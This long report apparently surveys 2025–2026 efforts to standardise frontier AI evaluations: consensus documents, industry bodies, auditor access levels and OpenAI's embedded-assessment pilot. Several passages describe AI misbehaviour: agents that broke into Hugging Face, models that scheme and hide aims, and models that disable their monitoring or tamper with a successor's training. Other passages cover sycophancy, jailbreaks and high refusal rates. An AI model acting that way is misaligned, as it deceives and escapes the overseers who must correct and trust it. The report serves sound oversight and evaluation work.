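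In February 2026 the Network published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The topics included clear objectives, transparency, report templates, and testing whole systems as well as models. A fuller best-practice document followed in July.

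The Network's July document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) and tests of AI agents, although the Network notes that many of the document's practices apply to agent tests.

These exclusions cover much of what matters for frontier AI systems. METR's test of Sol and AISI's network test both used agents, and OpenAI's jailbreak tests measured safeguards. Agent tests raise problems that question-and-answer tests do not, such as which tools to supply and when to stop a run. UK AISI says the Network plans to turn to agent evaluations next.

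NIST has also published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2. Because of that focus, it does not cover tests in which people probe a model by hand. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), both the draft and the Network's document give advice on disclosing results. ISED considers its own principles consistent with both, but notes that developers, government agencies and independent researchers disclose different things because they have different interests.

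The three documents agree, but they are not independent evidence of a worldwide consensus, because Canada and the United States both belong to the Network. Their overlap with the Delphi study's list of candidates is more informative because that list came from a separate literature review, though the review covered several documents from government bodies, including UK AISI.

Reuel and colleagues quote NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as calling its findings "preliminary" and a "partial assessment" even when its evaluations follow current best practices.

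### What published evaluations leave out

Evaluation Cards, the tool Reuel and colleagues named their paper after, gathers published results in one format and shows what information is missing. It does not give grades or pass marks. By the first half of 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

Most of these results lacked the information needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues looked at 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For example, 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. None of the agent benchmark results in the collection included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

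Developers' own reports had the largest gaps. The collection contained results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the outside evaluators reported only 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported 0.0%.

The benchmarks had little documentation in the tool. The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the tool takes much of its background information from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore lacked a description and could score low even if its original paper explained everything.

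The tool's field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark. The databases behind the tool may not collect such links, so the empty fields don't show that nobody preregisters AI evaluations. But a reader can't tell from the tool whether a result followed an earlier plan.

Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and others may come from how the evaluations were set up. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from evaluations that appear identical can differ by up to 20 percentage points, and describes one discrepancy that researchers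 traced to different harnesses.

These findings predate the Delphi's guidance, so they cannot show whether evaluators follow it, but they provide a baseline for later comparison. If developers still omit basic settings from their reports a year after the guidance, the agreement will have had little effect on how they report those settings. Better reporting would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the tests had improved. Reuel and colleagues also warn that the field has not widely adopted earlier documentation that evaluators had to fill in by hand.

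*Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that reports describe, in addition to technical settings, who the auditors are, the scope and methods of the evaluation, what resources the auditors could access, the integrity of the process and how the evaluation is reviewed. It found that most existing reports omitted important context such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access.

The Delphi's candidate items cover some of this context, including who built and ran an evaluation and a suggested statement of the designers' political or ideological commitments. But no sub-item on the printed list explicitly mentions who paid for the evaluation. Epoch AI could have answered every question about FrontierMath's design without naming OpenAI as its funder.

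## How do competing labs agree on common tests?

Labs were one of four groups in the Delphi study, which outsiders ran. Rival developers have also sought agreement among themselves, mostly by publishing practices that each company can adapt. In 2026, three of them began planning an organisation that would write more definite rules.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry association for frontier AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum interviews safety experts from its member companies, holds workshops with them, and publishes the practices they have in common. Its short issue briefs give general advice, and its longer technical reports go into detail.

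The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises evaluators to consult specialists in the risk they are testing and to word each task in several ways, because small changes to a prompt can alter the score. It also recommends testing ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks, and the finished product as well as the model inside it. The brief suggests publishing some test questions so that outsiders can judge the test's quality, and keeping the rest private to limit contamination of training data.

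The brief's advice on marginal risk leaves more room for dispute. Marginal risk is the danger a system adds to what people can already do with other tools, such as a search engine. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 24% can with a new AI model. The marginal risk is four percentage points. If the next lab compares its model with that one and finds 28%, it can also report four points. After five such releases the success rate has doubled to 40%, although no lab has reported an increase of more than four points. A common test would therefore have to fix the baseline as well as the task. The Forum lets the evaluator choose between marginal and absolute risk.

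The Forum's brief also does not report how many experts supported each practice or which proposals they rejected, so readers cannot tell whether a practice had unanimous support or was merely one that no member strongly opposed. The Delphi study does show that labs and auditors disagreed about piloting.

### What the Forum asks of outside assessments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside testers. The Forum distinguishes three purposes: confirming the developer's own work, checking its conclusions by different methods, and supplying skills the developer lacks. It also acknowledges weaknesses in most of the methods.

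| Type of assessment | What the outsider does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests, especially those with results near a danger threshold | The developer may be unable to share the same model or the full procedure |
| Methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure the danger they are meant to measure | Errors that appear only during a run go unnoticed |
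| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from test results to the release decision | Documents may not match how the safeguards work in practice |
| Open-ended assessment | Applies its own tests and methods | Methods vary in quality, and qualified experts are scarce |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | Attackers may find other methods after release |
| Supplementation | Designs specialised tests for the developer's own use | The work seldom checks the developer's claims |

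METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol was largely an open-ended assessment, since METR used its own tasks. A methodology review would instead have covered questions such as whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles.

The Forum recommends rigorous methods, relevant expertise, suitable access and secure handling of confidential information. It suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near one might also need independent tests. But the developer decides whether an outside assessment is appropriate, when it takes place and how deep it goes. The Forum sets no minimum testing time, and it advises developers to give assessors only the information they need. It also allows a company's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent.

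This makes the guidance almost impossible to breach. A member could still claim to have followed it after deciding that outside testing was inappropriate for its new model, or after giving an assessor only a few days.

The Frontier Model Forum favours this flexibility partly because few organisations can do these assessments, and a fixed requirement for every model could use up their time on low-risk releases. The Forum also says it is describing current practice because no technical standards for the assessments exist yet. It lists standard ways of conducting, documenting and reporting them as work still to be done.

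### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Sixteen companies made firmer promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would test whether a model had reached them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework with these details before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

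The signatories agreed on what a framework should contain, but each chose its own thresholds. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its promise.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded how fully twelve companies' frameworks met 65 criteria derived from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

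A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 52%, compared with 35% for the highest-scoring company. This gap of 17 points reflects differences between the frameworks, because it comes from good practices that some companies had and the leader did not. The remaining 48 points represent things that no company did fully. For example, the companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities that would make them pause development.

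The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Nuclear engineers can often estimate failure rates from decades of operating records, but AI developers have no comparable records for a catastrophe that has never happened. The grades also assess what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a company's testing may be better or worse than its grade suggests. Even so, the comparison shows that companies had promised to publish frameworks without adopting common rules for acting on test results.

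### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published their findings in August. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, and relaxed some of the external safeguards that might have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

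Anthropic focused on how models behave in simulated situations, including whether they help with misuse, flatter users or try to preserve themselves. It judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

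OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.

Which behaviour is better depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that two models each receive 100 questions:

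| Measure | Cautious model | Willing model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 70 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 24 | 60 |
| False answers | 6 | 30 |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 6% | 30% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 20% | 33% |

The cautious model makes fewer errors by either measure, but the willing model gives two and a half times as many correct answers, so two labs could agree on every number in the table and still rank the models differently.

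The companies warned that the exercise was not an exact comparison, because each knew its own models much better than its rival's and had developed its tests while working on them. Such tests may be good at catching faults their maker already knows about but poor at catching those peculiar to the rival's models. The companies also exchanged access to models without agreeing on a common set of tests, so the exercise produced two separate studies.

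The 2025 exercise showed that competitors could examine each other's products and publish unflattering results about their own. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, proposed that labs test one another's models before release. That would go further than the 2025 exercise, which covered models already on sale and so could not delay a launch.

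Regular testing of this kind would also need protection from disputes between the companies. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because it believed OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but this exception was at Anthropic's discretion.

### From a federal proposal to an industry body

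On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published a plan for a permanent US-led body that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and highly paid specialists.

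He modeled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

The federal version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. 李 also reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

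OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal.

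Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The companies had tentatively named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Most of what is publicly known about SAFA comes from this one report and its anonymous sources. OpenAI has confirmed the talks but not the details of the design.

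According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors. These tasks would address several weaknesses in the Forum's guidance. For instance, certification would mean that a body other than the auditor's client had checked the auditor's qualifications.

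The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. A second testing body could add capacity, or it could duplicate the government's work and let companies choose who tests their models.

The group also had not decided who would belong. SAFA would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, so its founders could influence whether a competitor falls under their rules. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

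Who would run and advise the body was also undecided. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR. Her experience would be useful, but she might be advising on standards that apply to her own organisation. 李 cautions that the companies had not contacted everyone on the list.

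### Meta's opposition

Zuckerberg rejected calls for the industry to coordinate on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that companies should take responsibility for the safety of their own products and that no public or private body should govern them.

Zuckerberg also argued that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A company could indeed lose customers if its product causes harm. But making each lab responsible for its own safety does not give outsiders comparable results, and customers cannot easily tell whether two labs mean the same thing by "safe".

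Meta has agreed to some joint work. On 29 September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the signatories are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Under the accord, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Meta could therefore take part in the meetings without accepting SAFA's authority.

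### Where FINRA gets its authority

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the securities industry, but its power comes from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises US securities markets. Most firms that trade securities for the public now have to join FINRA to do business.

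FINRA submits proposed rule changes to the SEC, which normally invites public comments and can reject them. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. A firm that thinks a penalty is unjust can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
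| Government role | The SEC supervises it | US-backed body | No government oversight |
| Participation | Compulsory for most firms that trade for the public | Voluntary, then a condition of US release | Membership rules undecided |
| Consequence of refusal | Loss of the right to do that business | Eventually, no release in the United States | Enforcement powers not set out |

SAFA would draw on industry expertise as FINRA does, but the law would not require labs to obey it the way it requires brokers to obey FINRA. A lab that disliked a result could leave, and a competitor that never joined could advertise an earlier launch. The founders could write penalties into a contract, but those would apply only to the companies that signed it.

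SEC supervision also helps FINRA with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. US courts have held that securities regulation can take precedence over antitrust law in some areas the SEC supervises. AI labs have no equivalent protection. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for safety discussions, and the Center for AI Safety suggests the White House Accord's provision for regular meetings might serve as one. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like an attempt to keep out competitors.

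### Can the leading labs write rules for everyone?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those labs writing them. Cohere competes with them, so it has a commercial interest in who writes the rules, but that does not make his concern wrong. A rule requiring every developer to use an expensive testing procedure would be much easier for Google to follow than for a small company.

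In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a discussion of Amodei's proposals, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. 李 reports a more practical doubt from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

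One argument for an industry body is that much of the expertise for testing frontier systems is inside the companies, and outsiders who write rules without it may require tests that do not work. Industry could also fund the body now, while a legislature may take years to provide a budget. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a FINRA-inspired body, answerable to the SEC, a reasonable way to solve a real coordination problem.

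The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the main danger is letting companies pay for the rules that govern them. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but there are still concerns that the public members' interests will change over time. For AI, the Council proposes that people with no industry funding define what counts as "safe" and "tested", while the companies pay for shared testing infrastructure. The labs' money would then go where it is most needed without funding decisions about thresholds, but the rule-writers would need another source of funds.

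FINRA offers little guidance on national security. Evaluating a frontier model might produce information almost as dangerous as instructions for breaking into a power grid, a risk that doesn't arise when examining a broker. A body with early access to every leading model would attract spies, so it would have to be more secure than an ordinary standards organisation while still publishing enough for people to trust its findings.

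SAFA had not publicly launched by early December 2026, and by then its likely founders were asking for more than self-regulation. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, notes his argument that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. It also reports that eleven weeks after his first call for coordination, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

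## What must outside evaluators be allowed to see and say?

Amodei's proposed legislation would put evaluators inside AI companies, but being there does not guarantee that they can find a problem or tell the public about it. A developer could satisfy a norm that only requires outside testing by giving an evaluator a few days with the finished model, withholding its training records, and cutting awkward passages from the report. Readers would learn that outsiders had tested the model, but not what they had been unable to check.

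Access, independence and the right to publish also depend on one another. The public learns little from an evaluator who has full access if the company can suppress the findings, or from one who can publish freely but has seen only what any customer could see. The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR described the balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided.

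### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

Some evaluators have tried to set minimum terms for their negotiations with developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, on 4 December 2025. Early adopters included Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

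AEF-1 gives 20 business days as a common minimum for testing and sets conditions meant to keep evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds a gap in each of these conditions. He says the employment check misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer pending. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but no clause expressly stops a competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman also considers the rules too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and he objects that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

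He illustrates the gaps with an invented case. A brother and sister found an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a harsh report would lose him both the job and any future evaluations.

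Most of these conflicts of interest are easy to fix. The Forum could add a waiting period between working for a company and evaluating it, and could bar evaluators from discussing jobs with a company during a test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, already bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Evaluators' worry that they won't be invited back is harder to address, because their own rules can't require a developer to invite them.

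### What an evaluator can conclude from each level of access

"Access" can mean anything from a customer account to a copy of the model's internal parameters. Three proposed access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine access to the model with technical information about it, and give evaluators and companies a common way to describe the access provided. The conclusions in the table follow from what an evaluator could try at each level.

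| Level | What the evaluator receives | What a test could establish | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (prompts in, answers out) and minimal information | That the model can do a task it completed | Whether it could do more without its safeguards |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, such as raw reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards, and substantial information | Whether refusals were hiding an ability | Whether further training or a look at the internals would reveal more |
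| AL3 | White-box access to the model's internals and comprehensive information | Whether an ability or tendency appears when the evaluator inspects or alters the model | How the company itself uses the model, and whether staff follow its safety rules |

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, was closest to AL2. At every level, one completed attack proves that a model can carry it out, while a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong prompts or ran out of time.

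Even white-box access covers only the model. A second scale, the AI Assurance Levels, grades how much confidence an audit can give in a developer's safety and security claims, including claims about how the company works. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited period. They could conclude that the evidence they saw supported particular claims, but not that those claims would still be true after the next update or that the company had shown them everything. At AAL-4, auditors would verify claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. They could rule out much more, but they still could not promise that a new model would behave like the last one.

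AAL-2 and AAL-3 lie between AAL-1 and AAL-4, and the auditor takes less on trust at each level. An AAL-2 audit could check more of the company's account against its own records, but a determined company might still hide something. An AAL-3 audit should make that harder, though it would not resist deception as fully as an AAL-4 audit. The proposal, as summarised by the consultancy RockCyber, sets AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, then, no audit can rule out that a company deliberately misled its auditors.

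### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Embedded evaluation puts an outside organisation's staff inside the developer. This goes beyond earlier practice at OpenAI, which says outsiders ran their own tests, reviewed its methods or had specialists try the model on real tasks.

Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model will not be enough to judge the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that had learned to hide such aims could pass the final tests, but its training record might show when the behaviour first appeared and what had rewarded it. Apollo therefore wants third parties to examine evidence that only the developer has: checkpoints (versions saved during training), the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's responses to warning signs.

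On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the heads of several evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from demand for their work.

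Under the letter's terms, a developer may not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and they can talk to relevant staff one to one. They keep full editorial control, though the developer may ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

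The signatories also want each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. This would make it harder for a developer to pick one sympathetic evaluator and present its view as the outside verdict. If an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion, the company should not be able to retaliate with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding should be secure.

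OpenAI published its own priorities and principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also expects several assessors, each covering the part that suits its expertise. They would examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. They would check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether staff followed its conditions. OpenAI wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions.

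The two documents differ more on access and disclosure. For tests of safeguards, OpenAI offers grey-box access, which is much less than its senior safety staff have. It also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own rules. Publishing that finding puts nobody at risk, and delaying it mainly spares the company embarrassment.

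### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them said the company had objected to their contact with outside organisations.

The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the attack from outside. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any intellectual property.

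Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and did not say which conversation it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

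OpenAI rejected this account. In a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter had disclosed, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The company told NPR, whose story KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

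The public evidence does not show which side is right. OpenAI has not released its findings, and an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep a personnel investigation private. The researchers have made specific public statements, but they are describing their own conduct. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have had good reasons it cannot share, but expects the dismissals to discourage other employees from speaking even if it did.

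Evaluators rely on staff to tell them which records exist and which results looked odd. Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who do not know what they are allowed to say will probably say less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

Evaluators without a contract may be breaking the developer's terms of use when they try to defeat a model's safeguards, and could lose their accounts or receive legal threats. Researchers have therefore asked for safe harbors, which are legal or contractual promises not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop of researchers from academia, industry and government supported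 the idea. They compared AI with software security, where researchers already have legal protections, established ways to report a flaw and sometimes a reward for finding one.

A safe harbor would mostly help people who test products already on sale. It would not give anyone access to an unreleased model. It also would not override a confidentiality agreement, so embedded evaluators have to negotiate protection in their contracts.

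### The arrangements in place by December 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its pilot. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI promised access, depending on the assessment, to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

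Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both organisations have published enough about their terms for a comparison with the Forum's letter.

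| Issue | Forum's letter | Transluce's terms | Apollo's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No payment that depends on findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Own rule removes staff with a financial interest |
| Access | Equal to highly privileged employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Selected models, training records and approved staff |
| Editorial control | Full | Yes, but no results on internal-only models | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
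| Redactions | Time-limited, for listed reasons | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Openness about limits | Nature of access and terms of the evaluation | Will list requests that OpenAI refused | May explain what it could not assess |

Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides every request for further access. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

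In its first assessment, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

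Goodfire's role is closest to a supplier's. It will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence, but a company that has discussed a sale with OpenAI is less well placed to criticise it than one that has not.

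Critics outside the pilot focused on assessors' conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

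The programme therefore increases access but still falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. METR lists an independent assessment in October 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the other company that had promised to embed evaluators.

### Testing a single safety claim

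Apollo has organised its pilot around four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim gives an evaluator something specific to refute, unlike the general question of whether a model is safe.

Under OpenAI's own definition, a safety claim must name the risks and conditions it covers. A checkable version of the claim about internal use would therefore specify the model, the dates, the kind of work and the actions that count as subversion. It might state that, during two named months, a particular model working as a coding agent for OpenAI's staff never tried to disable its monitoring or tamper with its successor's training.

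One confirmed attempt would refute that claim. To look for one, Apollo would need the session records, including the model's reasoning, and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring system. It would also need a random sample of sessions that raised no alert, because an attempt that evaded the monitor would appear only there. Employees would have to explain the ambiguous cases. For example, an agent that switches off a logging tool may be subverting oversight or following an engineer's request.

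Suppose that Apollo reads n randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt. Let p be the true share of sessions that contain one, and d the chance that a reviewer recognises an attempt on reading it. The probability of finding nothing is:

(1 − dp)^n

The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value that makes this probability 5%. For small p it is roughly:

p ≈ 3 / (dn)

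With 3,000 sessions and reviewers who never miss an attempt, the upper limit on the rate of attempts is 0.1%. If reviewers recognise only half of the attempts, the limit doubles to 0.2%. A million sessions could then include up to 2,000 attempts, even though Apollo found none. The share of attempts that reviewers recognise, d, depends partly on Apollo's fourth claim, because reviewers will miss more attempts if the model's written reasoning no longer shows what it is doing.

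If Apollo found an attempt at subversion, it would publish that the claim was false, and OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential details but not the conclusion. If Apollo found none, it could report that the sample contained no attempts and state the 0.2% limit and the assumption behind it, but it could not report that the model had never attempted subversion.

A case might also depend heavily on an employee's explanation. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to attest that an engineer had ordered the logging tool switched off, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and that the case remained unresolved.

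### Is access worth what it costs?

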